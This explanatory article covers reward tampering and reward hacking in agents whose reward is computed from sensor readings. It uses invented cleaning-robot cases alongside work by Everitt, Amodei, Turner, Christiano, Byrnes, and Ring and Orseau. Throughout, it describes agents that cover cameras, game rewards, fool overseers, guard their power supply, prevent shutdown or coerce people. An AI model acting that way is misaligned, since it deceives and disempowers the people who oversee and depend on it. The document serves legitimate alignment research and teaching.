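# Sensor-based objectives: how a reward defined on observations can reach beyond its intended scope

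## What it means to compute an objective from a sensor

A sensor-based objective is a goal that an artificial agent receives as a number computed from sensor readings, such as a camera image, a thermometer value or a test score. Designers use these numbers because a machine needs something it can measure, and what they care about is usually harder to measure. For example, a heating controller receives the temperature at one spot on a wall, while its designers care about the comfort of the people in the house. Temperature and comfort usually change together closely enough that the difference doesn't matter.

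The difference between a sensor reading and the result it is meant to measure starts to matter once a capable system works hard to raise the reading. A high reading can occur without the result the designers intended, and it can depend on parts of the world they never meant to include. A system that has to keep the reading high for a long time also has a reason to manage everything the reading depends on, possibly including a power supply, a camera and the people who could switch them off. Researchers study this problem mostly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, so the basic vocabulary comes from that field.

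### Agents, rewards and horizons

Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, reduces the set-up to a few terms that psychology, economics and control engineering could share. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the world is everything else. At each step the agent takes an action and receives both an observation and a reward, which is a single number. The observation gives possibly incomplete information about the state of the world, which is how the world is at that moment, whether or not any sensor shows it. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action based on what it has received so far, and the best policy is the one with the highest total reward.

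How much of the world the state must include depends on the agent's task. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the positions of the dirt and the furniture may be enough, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) note in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. For an agent that acts in the wider world, the state may have to be the entire universe as physics describes it, because so many things could change the picture from a camera.

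The rewards add up over some period, and the horizon is how far into the future the agent counts them. Some designers set a fixed number of steps. Others shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the agent maximizes

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

When γ is close to 1, distant rewards still count substantially, but when γ = 0 only the next reward counts. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call the latter myopic training in *MONA*. Discounted sums suit jobs that never finish, such as keeping a floor clean. Sutton points out that a goal of the form "reach this state" cannot express this kind of maintenance.

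Sutton also places the source of the reward in the world, outside the agent's "direct control". The word "direct" matters because the agent cannot simply assign itself a large reward, but it may be able to raise the reward indirectly through actions that change the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes this point about physical hardware. Some sensor or set of transistors has to compute even the score of a board game, and an agent with a broad enough range of actions could in principle tamper with it.

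### Many states, one reading

Robots rarely have access to the full state. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics* (2021) explains that, because of errors in measurement and perception, a robot can get the same observation from several different states and be unable to tell them apart. A POMDP is the standard mathematical description of an agent that has to act while unsure of the state. In the textbook version, the reward still depends on the true state. For example, a robot rewarded for gripping a cup gets the reward only if it has gripped the cup, even if it can't tell whether it has.

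A sensor-based objective computes reward from a reading, so any two states that produce the same reading earn the same reward. Amodei and colleagues list this among the causes of bad behaviour under the heading "Partially Observed Goals". They give the example of a fictional office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing fewer messes and can earn a high reward by disabling its own vision.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reports that, in principle, there is always a reward function, written in terms of actions and observations, that is equivalent to optimizing the true objective. But this function often involves complicated dependencies across long stretches of time and is too hard to use in practice. Designers tend to score the latest sensor reading because scoring the whole record is too difficult.

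Everitt and colleagues distinguish the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives, from the intended reward, which is the number it would receive if reward tracked what the designers want. The reward process is everything that produces the observed reward: the sensors, the program that turns their readings into a number (the reward function), and often a channel through which people correct or retrain that program.

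### A cleaning robot under a ceiling camera

The following case is invented, and so are all its numbers. A robot cleans a room. Once an hour a program takes a picture from a ceiling camera, works out how much of the floor in the picture is clean, and passes the robot that figure as its reward. The camera hangs near the door, so the picture also takes in a stretch of corridor. If r is the clean share of the room and c the clean share of the corridor, the reading is

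0.8r + 0.2c

Both shares and the reading start at 0.5. The designers want a clean room and a corridor that people can walk through. The reward process consists of the camera and its lens, the power cable, the program with its two weights, and a caretaker who can change the weights or take the camera down.

The sensor already gives the same reading for states that the designers would want to distinguish. The reading is 0.9 both when the room is spotless and the corridor is half clean, and when the room's cleanliness is 0.875 and the corridor is spotless.

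The robot can do three jobs. It can clean the room in one hour, close the corridor to walkers and clean it in two, or attach a photograph of a clean floor over the lens in three. Once the photograph is in place, the reading stays at 1.0 regardless of the state of the real floors. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the reading changes only when a job is finished and, for now, that a clean floor stays clean.

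A robot with a horizon of one hour does best by cleaning the room, which brings the reading to 0.9. An hour spent on either of the other jobs leaves it at 0.5. The robot also gains nothing by starting one of those longer jobs after cleaning, because neither would raise the reading within the hour.

Over four hours the order changes:

| Plan | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
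| Clean the room, then stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Clean the room, then fix the photograph | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Clean the room, then close and clean the corridor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.8 |

Plans that start with one of the longer jobs do worse. The photograph alone gives 3.0, and the corridor followed by the room gives 3.1. So the best four-hour plan starts with the room, as the designers wanted, and then shuts the corridor, which other people need.

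Suppose the dirt comes back. From the fifth hour on, keeping the real floors clean then subtracts 0.05 an hour from the robot's total, while the photograph needs no upkeep. The corridor plan now nets 0.95 an hour and the photograph plan 1.0. The two plans are tied at 5.7 after six hours, and the photograph plan leads from the seventh. After a hundred hours the totals are 95.0 and 99.7, and the second robot has long since stopped cleaning the room. It could also start with the corridor plan and switch to the photograph later, but over a long enough run, any plan that keeps cleaning totals less than one that ends with the photograph over the lens.

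With the same camera, formula and three jobs, a longer horizon and a small running cost were enough to change the best plan from cleaning to covering the lens. Farquhar and colleagues would call covering the lens with the photograph a multi-step reward hack, meaning an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps together to reach its high total. Here, the plan takes three hours at the lens and earns nothing extra until the last. They think such strategies can be much harder to detect than single bad actions, partly because early steps can undermine the means of judging later ones.

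### The corridor, the photograph and the power cable

The corridor is an example of an over-broad reading, which comes from a working, unaltered sensor but depends on more of the world than the designers meant to include. The picture is accurate and the program does its sum correctly, but the 0.2 makes the robot's reward depend on a floor that nobody asked it to manage. Cropping the picture would fix this, because a designer can identify the pixels that show the corridor. A thermometer's reading can't be cropped, because it combines the effects of the radiator, the oven and the sun through the window into one number.

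Putting the photograph in front of the camera is input tampering. Roughly, an agent tampers with the input when it changes the relation between the world and the reading beyond the range that the designers intended. Some change is normal (a robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows), so whether a change counts as tampering depends on the designers' intentions as well as on the hardware. The hardware may still work perfectly. Everitt and colleagues note that a camera with a picture in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it. But the picture breaks the link between the reading and the floor.

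The robot's incentive to tamper with a sensor also depends on whether it needs that sensor for anything else. If the robot steered by the ceiling camera, the photograph would block its view, which Everitt and colleagues count as a partial deterrent to tampering. But if the camera serves only to compute the reward, a robot that steers by its own sensors can cover it and still find its way.

Protection keeps the reading from falling instead of pushing it up. Both the honest robot and the cheating one depend on the camera having power. Suppose either robot has 1,000 hours ahead of it at about 1.0 an hour, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody unplugs the camera at the start and the reading drops to zero for good. That risk lowers its expected total by 1.0, as much as losing a whole hour of perfect readings. With four hours ahead, the same risk lowers it by 0.004. A long horizon can therefore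 make even small threats to the reading worth the effort of preventing.

Some of an agent's effort to control its sensor reading is welcome, such as keeping the lens free of dust. The worry is that the reading also depends on people, and whoever looks after the sensor can change the reading more than dust can. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would have reason to take control of how its reward is supplied. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes their work for general readers. In its example, the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera and then perhaps eliminates anyone who might take it off.

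That conclusion rests on assumptions about very capable agents. The cleaning robot example does not establish it and only shows where the reason would come from. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event when it can cause the event and the event raises its observed reward. A robot that cannot lock a door therefore has no instrumental goal to lock the caretaker out, however long its horizon.

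### Hacking and tampering

Reward hacking is a broader term than tampering. Farquhar and colleagues use it to mean getting a high reward in a way that the designer would not want if they understood it, which includes both closing the corridor and using the photograph. Everitt and colleagues reserve "tampering" for improper influence on the reward process itself. Closing the corridor is not tampering in this sense, because the robot does not interfere with the camera, the program or the caretaker.

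Much reward hacking does not involve tricking a sensor. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes and makes messes to have more to clean. Another is rewarded for the amount of cleaning supplies it uses, and pours bleach down the drain. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) also describes a cleaning robot, with no camera in the example. The true reward is 1 for a clean attic, 1.5 for a clean bedroom and 3 for a clean kitchen. The kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms together, but a simplified reward can rank them the other way round, and the robot then cleans the wrong rooms. A simplified reward for this house is open to hacking exactly when it ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order from the true reward.

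Tampering has a second form besides the photograph, called reward function tampering. The robot might change the program so that any picture scores 1.0, or mislead the caretaker into changing it. The camera's picture stays accurate, but the program no longer scores it correctly.

Papers use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" in different ways. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) treats reward tampering as a form of reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes between models hacking a flawed reward during training and "gaming" a flawed task specification in deployment. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses "specification gaming" for models that, without training on the task, score well on the observed reward but badly on a hidden safety objective.

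Distinguishing tampering from other kinds of hacking is useful in practice because a remedy for tampering may not prevent the others. Everitt and colleagues propose several ways to design agents that have no instrumental goal to tamper, but they concede that these designs don't solve the problem of specifying a good reward function. For example, a cleaning robot with no reason to touch the lens would still close the corridor if given four hours.

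## Arguments about which part of the world a reading covers

The hypothetical cleaning robot shuts the corridor and covers the lens because its reward depends only on the picture. Its behaviour raises the question of whether a machine that acts to hold a sensor reading at some value has a goal about the reading or about what the reading measures.

### Dennett's thermostat

The philosopher Daniel Dennett addressed this question in *The Intentional Stance*, and *Locality of goals* (Shimi, 2020) builds on his answer. Dennett is willing to grant even a thermostat a few beliefs and desires, such as the belief that the room is too cold, but he argues that they have little content. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler, so strictly it can believe only that some A is too F or too G, and that if it wants the A to be more F it should do K. The same mechanism could control the amount of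 water in a tank or the speed of a train if it had different input and output devices.

Dennett thinks that richer machines differ from a plain thermostat. Suppose the thermostat gains a camera, a position sensor and enough reasoning ability to work out the room's temperature from all its inputs. Each addition makes it less suited to controlling anything but this room's heating. Eventually we can't imagine it working in any other setting, and Dennett says we then describe it as having beliefs about heat and about this very room. Such a machine would also detect being moved, while a plain thermostat may react identically in two very different places.

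Shimi concludes that the plain thermostat's goal is the state of its sensor. Unless we treat that goal as a stand-in for something else, a candle under the sensor satisfies it as well as a warm room does. Even a robot with an accurate model of the whole house could pursue only a sensor reading. For this reason, Shimi separates how a system models the world from how much its goal concerns the world beyond itself.

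### How far a goal reaches

Shimi measures this by locality, which is defined using a model of the world that includes the system. A goal's locality is proportional to 1/r, where r is the radius of the smallest ball, centred on the system, that contains enough information to tell whether the system has achieved the goal. The goal "my sensor reaches 23" is about as local as a goal can be. Keeping the room at 23 °C is less local, and a world without deaths from cancer is much less local still.

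The ball can extend through time as well as space. Shimi imagines a series of robots that want to twitch as much as possible, the first over the next second, the second over the next two seconds, and so on up to one that wants this for the whole future. The radius in time grows at each step, although the robot never needs to look beyond its own body.

Shimi uses the locality of a goal to distinguish two kinds of danger. A very local goal risks wireheading, in which the agent produces its own reward signal instead of doing the task the signal is meant to reward. A goal in the environment, such as a warm room, removes that shortcut because fooling the thermometer doesn't warm the room. But it risks giving the agent instrumental goals. An agent that wanted to end all deaths from cancer, for example, would have uses for money, laboratories and protection against being switched off. The agent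 may also destroy things of value that the goal leaves out.

This trade-off is less clear-cut for an agent with a long horizon. Shimi's radius measures what one has to inspect to check the goal, which can be much less than what one has to control to achieve it. Checking whether a sensor shows 23 only requires looking at the sensor, but keeping it at 23 for ten years can depend on causes hundreds of kilometres away. An agent with a local goal can therefore have both a shortcut and a wide set of instrumental goals. For example, the robot that covers its lens still has a reason to guard the camera's power cable.

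One commenter on Shimi's essay objected that the distance depends on the state of the world. The goal "Keep this room above 23 degrees" is local while the room stays where it is, but someone could move the room to the other side of the continent, or cut it into four pieces and send each to a different galaxy. For almost any goal about the environment, the worst-case distance has no limit. The commenter suspected that the measure would then take only two values, roughly zero for environmental goals and roughly one for the rest.

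The commenter also pointed out that distance differs from size. On Shimi's definition, a goal about one vase on the far side of the galaxy has the same locality as a goal about the entire galaxy. A measure of the size of the region that matters would separate the two. Shimi took locality from distributed computing, where it describes how far across a network a computer must gather information to work out its own output. In reply to another reader, Shimi noted that researchers in that field also study the volume of the network that a problem requires, which can be very different from a ball containing everything within a given distance.

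A further objection is that an agent has access to the world only through its inputs, its internal state and its record of what it has done. Someone who wants to eat an ice cream can never completely rule out that a magician or a virtual reality machine has fooled them. The commenter therefore proposed asking how far one must look to reach a chosen level of confidence. On this view, a goal "about the environment" really draws on inputs, internal state and outputs together, which gives the agent the best available tools for noticing deception. Even so, an agent with no wish to wirehead could do so by accident unless it actively looks for signs that something has corrupted its inputs.

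These objections make locality hard to quantify, but they don't remove the distinction Shimi was trying to draw. A robot that checks for a blocked lens and clears it still behaves differently from one that accepts whatever picture it receives.

### An apricot on a plate

Designers face the same limit when they train an agent, because they can influence it only through its inputs. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in Arbital's *Environmental goals*, in which the designers want one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video of the room, and a person sends it a reward signal by pressing a button whenever they see an apricot on the plate. As long as the reward comes exactly when an apricot is on the plate, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to supply the apricot.

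A more capable agent could also make cheap fake apricots that fool the observer, take control of the button, alter the connection between the button and the signal the agent receives, or take over the signal directly. The designers intended only one effective way to get the reward, but the agent's new abilities have added several.

Yudkowsky turns this into a toy problem that researchers could give to a learning program, though it was untested when he wrote. It has four ingredients at each time t:

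- E₁, …, Eₙ are facts about the environment that the agent can't observe directly. E₁ is the goal, and equals 1 when there is an apricot on the plate.
- S is the agent's main input, a complicated function of the environment that plays the part of the camera.
- A is the agent's action, which affects the environment at the next step.
- R is the reward, which depends on the environment and the action.

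In an initial training phase, the program restricts the agent's actions. If an action is a list of numbers, for instance, the program might clip each number to between 0 and 0.5. Only the first m environmental variables then change. The others stay at zero, and while they do, R equals E₁, so the reward measures the goal perfectly.

The program then lifts the restriction, so the remaining variables can change too. Some of their values produce reward even when E₁ is 0, and are easier to bring about than supplying apricots. In the simplest case, E₂ is 1 when something is holding the button down, and R is 1 whenever E₁ or E₂ is 1. E₂ is always 0 during training, so all of the agent's data fits both the rule "apricots bring reward" and the rule "the button brings reward", and more data from the same phase would not distinguish them. Yudkowsky expects that standard methods would produce an agent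 that first learns to supply apricots and later switches to the easier way to get reward.

A solution would be an agent that behaves as if it wants E₁ to be 1 and uses its wider range of actions to achieve this more effectively. The second requirement rules out simply preventing the agent from learning anything new. Yudkowsky adds that the agent should at some point also be able to interfere with the camera, for example by putting a television screen in front of it. Otherwise the agent might pass the test by learning to pursue a certain kind of picture, and it would deliver apricots only because the toy world didn't allow faked pictures.

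He outlines two approaches. One treats the apricot as a hidden cause of the agent's sense data and tries to make that cause the agent's goal. Statisticians already have methods for reasoning about hidden causes, such as Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. The designers would need a training phase in which the agent is passive, doesn't interfere with their signals, and receives data that single out E₁. They would also need an algorithm that keeps pursuing E₁ once the agent can break the link between E₁ and its senses.

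The other approach trains the agent to avoid tampering. The designers repeatedly widen the agent's range of actions, each time opening an easier way to get R without an apricot. At first, a supplementary signal Q indicates to the agent when it has obtained R by a fake route. Later, the designers switch Q off to see whether the agent has learned to avoid tampering in general. They can't just leave Q on as a safeguard, because the test's results can apply to more capable agents only if the agent becomes able to interfere with Q as well.

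Yudkowsky thinks this second approach is much closer to something researchers could try with existing software, but he doubts that it addresses the underlying problem. The agent may learn only to avoid one kind of interference of its own. If a stranger started meddling with the reward button, an agent that had identified the apricot as its goal should keep supplying apricots, but Yudkowsky is less hopeful about an agent that had only learned not to tamper. He still considers the approach worth trying, since in the best case the agent would learn to identify causes to solve the problem it was set.

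### Scoring one picture at a time

The apricot example relies on faked apricots and captured buttons. Turner (2019), in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want*, argues that a reward on observations can fail even without wireheading. He considers a Markovian reward function, which depends only on the present observation, and assumes it is otherwise ideal. For each picture from the agent's camera, it returns the score that a wise and moral person would give after thinking about the picture at length.

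Even this person often couldn't give a sensible score. A completely black picture might or might not mean that all is well and the lights are off. A picture of people dying is terrible if it is real, but it could be a perfect forgery. Since many states can produce the same picture, Turner concludes that there may be no reward function of this kind for which most of the best policies lead to good behaviour. He assumes that the agent is farsighted, can work out the best policy and can't see the whole world at once.

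A variation on the invented cleaning robot shows how this can happen. This version leaves out the corridor and adds a rug to the room. The robot can sweep the dirt under the rug in one hour, after which the ceiling camera shows a clean floor. Or it can carry the dirt to the bin, and the camera shows the robot at the bin after one hour and a clean floor after two. The clean floor looks identical either way. The robot can also stay at the bin. The designers can choose any numbers for p, the reward for a picture of the clean floor, and b, the reward for a picture of the robot at the bin.

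| Plan | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep the dirt under the rug | p | p | 2p |
| Carry the dirt to the bin, then return | b | p | b + p |
| Go to the bin and stay there | b | b | 2b |

The designers want the middle plan, but its total is always halfway between the other two. If p is larger than b, the rug plan has the highest total. If b is larger, the robot does best by standing at the bin, and if they are equal, all three plans tie. No choice of numbers makes the intended plan the single best one, even if the example runs for more hours. The camera works perfectly throughout, and the robot never touches it.

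The example also shows why Turner says that alignment is a property of a reward function in an environment, not of the reward function alone. Without the rug, a reward for pictures of a clean floor works well. Turner's own example is a reward that increases with the number of blue pixels in the agent's view, which sounds like a reward for looking at blue objects. An agent that can show itself solid blue images forever would get more reward by doing that. But the designers may have arranged the environment so that looking at blue objects is the only way to get the reward. To find out, they have to study how the world changes in response to the agent's actions, which makes their job much harder.

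Turner allows several exceptions. The problem doesn't arise when the agent can observe the complete state. For that case he cites a theorem that, in a deterministic world with finitely many states, some Markovian reward function is maximised only by desirable behaviour. A rich enough stream of observations probably eases the problem. The argument also doesn't apply to methods in which people grade whole sequences of observations, or to methods that update the agent on something other than this kind of reward.

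A rule that scored two successive pictures together would be enough in the room with the rug, because it could penalize a floor that goes from dirty to clean without a trip to the bin. Turner thinks that, in general, the argument still applies to a rule that scores the most recent observations together, unless it scores an extremely large number of them.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarized the post for a newsletter, gave an example where the camera is accurate. Suppose we want an agent to gather all the blue blocks in a room, and we reward it for having blue in its view. This may work well if the agent can only pick up and move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and some blue paint. Shah saw Turner's argument as a more general version of the wireheading argument, which applies even to an AI that can't wirehead, as long as it can find a plan for high reward that the designer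 didn't intend. Another commenter suggested computing the reward from the agent's own model of the world, which is known as belief-based reward.

Turner no longer endorses the post. He now considers it a mistake to treat a reward function as specifying a goal, because reward in training often acts more like a setting for how strongly each experience changes the agent. This affects any prediction about what a trained agent will try to do, but not the arithmetic in the rug example, which concerns only which plan collects the most reward.

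### More cameras for the vault

A second camera under the rug would solve the cleaning robot's problem, since the two clean-looking floors would no longer produce the same reading. Turner's exceptions for rich and complete observations seem to support adding sensors in general, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) argues against relying on them for a very capable system.

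The SmartVault is an imaginary building full of sensors and mechanical devices that protects a diamond. People can watch the room through a camera, but the devices are too complicated for them to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI contains a predictor, a learned model that takes the camera's recent video and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video gets a high score from the second model.

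Some of those actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. A high-scoring plan might stop the thief, but it might also replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Each of these plans produces a video that shows a diamond on its pedestal.

The owners could install more cameras and have them watch one another, so that an intruder would find it hard to tamper with all of them at once. Christiano and colleagues think that many independent sensors are a good precaution but not enough, for two reasons. First, extra sensors may stop being effective once the system can carry out sophisticated enough plans, and the owners could only learn from experience whether the sensors work at a given level of ability. Second, it seems unnecessarily dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI, which would still be searching for plans that fool its owners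 while holding back what it knows.

Extra cameras make deception harder, but if the AI's score depends on all of them, each new one also gives the AI a reason to control more hardware and more people.

Christiano and colleagues would prefer to ask the AI for the information it has. A predictor that correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show has, in some sense, information about the tampering. The owners could train an additional part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay honest in cases that people can't follow.

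Two different reporters would pass that training. A direct translator looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Both give the same answers in the simple cases, so the training data can't distinguish them. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the simulator scores better because it copies those mistakes. But when a plan fools people into thinking the diamond is safe, the simulator reports that it is safe, so the owners' score still rewards convincing pictures.

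Better training data would help only up to a point. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could find. A human operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9, while an observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. If the operator labels the case, a reporter that imitates the observer gets it wrong, which seems to favour the honest reporter. But a reporter that checks every flaw a person might think of would also pass, and it would still miss an attack that depended on facts about transistors that no human knows.

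These arguments are deliberately worst-case. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails, however unlikely. Their analysis therefore doesn't estimate how often a well-instrumented vault would fail in practice. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* addresses the narrower problem of detecting whether a plan puts a screen in front of the camera. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, returns to the vault and tries to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that the cameras will merely show it staying. Researchers have since built benchmarks for detecting tampered measurements.

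### Rewards from heart rates and exam results

Other researchers want AI systems to learn from many more measurements. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, predict that AI agents will come to learn mostly from their own interactions with the world over months or years. They argue that the rewards should come from those interactions too. Sutton's earlier lecture slides had listed reward, or "goals in terms of experience", as one of four steps by which AI has become more grounded, learnable and scalable.

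Silver and Sutton object to human prejudgement. Developers of language models typically have a person judge the system's answer before anyone has seen what happens when somebody acts on it. An agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its judges fail to appreciate. Silver and Sutton instead propose grounded rewards, which are signals that arise from the environment. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels. A language tutor could use exam results, and a system working on global warming could use measured carbon dioxide levels. People can also supply grounded rewards, for example by reporting whether a cake tasted good after eating it.

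Silver and Sutton recognize that a single measurement wouldn't let users steer an agent towards whatever they want, so they sketch a two-level arrangement. At the lower level, the agent maximizes a combination of measurements that a neural network selects to suit the user's request. If the user says "improve my fitness", the network might return a function of heart rate, sleep and steps taken. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied they are, and the system uses that report to adjust the combination. A small amount of human feedback could then direct a large amount of learning.

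They think this could also make agents safer. Their example is the thought experiment about an AI that maximizes paperclips until it has used up the Earth's resources. In their arrangement, signs of human concern would change the reward before that happened, much as people revise targets when they see somebody gaming them. They concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and say that agents acting on their own over long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene.

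Steven Byrnes, who works on alignment for reinforcement learning agents, agrees that powerful AI will probably look like this, but argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that the proposed rewards would produce dangerous behaviour. If "steps taken" means the steps a wearable tracker records, the AI can attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward requires real exercise, the AI could force the user to train without end and prevent them from turning it off. An AI with five years to raise someone's Spanish exam result could accumulate money and copies of itself in case they prove useful, or it could bribe or threaten whoever runs the exam.

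The tracker on the paint shaker is input tampering. Forced exercise isn't, so a more tamper-resistant tracker would do nothing about it.

Byrnes expects Silver and Sutton to answer that the upper level would catch such behaviour. He quotes a podcast interview in which Silver says that a system that understood people's distress signals would change course once its paperclips began to upset them, though Silver doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that feedback is just another signal, and that an AI whose reward includes happiness signals can force people to give them, or change people so that they do.

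Byrnes mainly criticises the two-level arrangement for choosing only among rewards of the same kind. Suppose the lower-level reward is a weighted combination of 100 measurements, such as body mass index, company profits and "likes" on Facebook. If every possible set of weights leads a capable agent to dangerous behaviour, choosing the weights cleverly doesn't help. Byrnes calls this a "100-dimensional snake pit". He acknowledges that the proposal is vague and that he is interpreting it.

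Neither side offers an experiment, and the disagreement is largely about timing. Silver and Sutton rely on people to notice a bad reward and correct it. Byrnes accepts that this works today. If a boat in a racing game scores points by going in circles, its programmers switch it off, change the reward and train it again. He thinks this method will fail once an agent can plan around obstacles in the real world, because a programmer who might switch it off is then one of the obstacles. In his view, rewards that cover only the next hour might reduce the danger, but they would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

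Sutton replied to Byrnes on X on April 25, 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 panel where Sutton called it an unnecessary presumption that letting AI set its own goals would be catastrophic. That view concerns how much freedom AI systems should have and does not address what an agent would do with a step tracker.

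A commenter under Byrnes's post argued that gaming the reward might also hold back an AI's abilities. An AI that earns its reward with papers that look convincing but are wrong won't become a great scientist, so companies may have to solve the problem before their systems become dangerous. Byrnes replied that companies could get by with something much simpler. They could give a person a reward button and tell them to press it only after the AI has earned them a billion dollars and they have had time to check for anything improper. He expects this to work, and to be very profitable, until the AI can seize the button.

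## Models of ideal agents that can control their own inputs

To examine Byrnes's claim about the reward button without building such an AI, one can assume an agent that reasons perfectly, give it a way to change its own inputs, and work out which actions earn it the most reward.

### A universal agent with a delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau start from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an agent that can learn to act in any computable environment. The agent treats every computer program that could have produced its past observations as a candidate for the world it is in, and gives each candidate a starting weight, called a prior. In AIXI, a program of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. At each step, the agent averages the value of each possible action over the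 candidates that still fit its history, and takes the action with the highest average.

No real computer could run this procedure. Ring and Orseau use it because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes it useful for studying the limits of agents that people could build.

A utility function gives each history of actions and observations a score, and a horizon function sets how much future scores count. Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ only in these two functions.

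| Agent | What earns it utility | Does it keep using the delusion box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximizing | The reward number contained in each observation | Yes |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a fixed goal, once, and the sooner the better | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next input | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Having ruled out as many candidate worlds as possible by a set time in the future | No |

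The delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Each action consists of an ordinary action, which goes to the outside world, and a small program, which goes to the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. The box is an idealized version of the photograph over the cleaning robot's lens, since the agent can put any picture in front of the camera and doing so takes no time.

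### When the reward agent uses the box

The agent doesn't know at the start that the box exists. Let P(DB) be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects if the box exists and the agent leaves it alone. Rewards range from 0 to 1.

If the agent programs the box to show a reward of 1, it expects more than P(DB) per step, even if it counts nothing for the case where no box exists. If it doesn't use the box, it gets r̄ in a world that has one and at most 1 in a world that doesn't, so it expects less than

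P(DB)·r̄ + (1 − P(DB)) = 1 − P(DB)·(1 − r̄)

The agent must therefore prefer the box by the time P(DB) is larger than this expression. Collecting the terms gives P(DB)·(2 − r̄) > 1, or

P(DB) > 1/(2 − r̄)

With r̄ = 0.5, the agent switches by the time it is 67% sure that the box exists. With r̄ = 0.9, the threshold is 91%, and with r̄ = 0.99, it is about 99%. A higher reward for honest work therefore delays the switch but doesn't prevent it, because the threshold stays below 100% for any r̄ below 1, and Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become as sure as it needs to be.

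The formula also favors honest work, because it assumes that the agent would earn a perfect reward in any world without a box. If honest work instead earns r̄ whether or not there is a box, the box is better when P(DB) exceeds r̄. For r̄ = 0.5, this lowers the threshold from 67% to 50%.

The goal-seeking agent will choose the delusion box even when it assigns the box a much lower probability. Its horizon function halves the value of the goal with each step of delay, so it favors the quickest route. Suppose reaching the goal without faking observations takes ten steps, but three fake observations would satisfy it. Ring and Orseau's condition for choosing the box is then P(DB) > 2³⁻¹⁰, a threshold below 1%.

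A prediction-seeking agent does best when its inputs are easy to predict. The real world is complicated, and the agent would make many errors while learning about it. Once it believes there is a box, it can program the box to output something trivial and predict that perfectly.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent abstains

The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility only when an observation rules out candidate worlds. The delusion box's output can't do this for long, because the agent wrote the program that produces it. At most, the agent learns that its world contains a delusion box, but many different worlds could lie behind that box. To tell them apart, the agent needs observations from the real world, which it would lose if the box overwrote them.

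Ring and Orseau argue this for the version of the agent that already knows its environment fully, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for a general AI. That design is a poor fit for a task like cleaning a room, though, because an agent designed to seek only knowledge has no reason to stop an experiment that makes a mess. Hibbard's later remedy, an agent that computes its utility from a learned model of the world, is closer to what most designers need.

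### From one number to staying alive

So far the agents have had nothing to lose by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau next let the environment read and rewrite the agent's program. The environment can then replace the agent with a different one, which makes the agent mortal in a sense.

They also define a survival agent for comparison. Its utility is 1 at every step where its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that, under certain conditions, the best reward-maximizing agent behaves exactly like this survival agent.

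The argument uses a special case with two conditions. First, only two programs are possible, the original agent and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. Second, the world's real output fits inside the part of the observation that carries information, so the agent can fake its reward and still see everything else. The original program sets the box to show a reward of 1 while it runs, and the reward is 0 if the simpleton has replaced it. The reward is thus 1 exactly when the original program is intact, which is also when the survival agent gets a 1. Because the two agents also have the same horizon, their best actions are the same.

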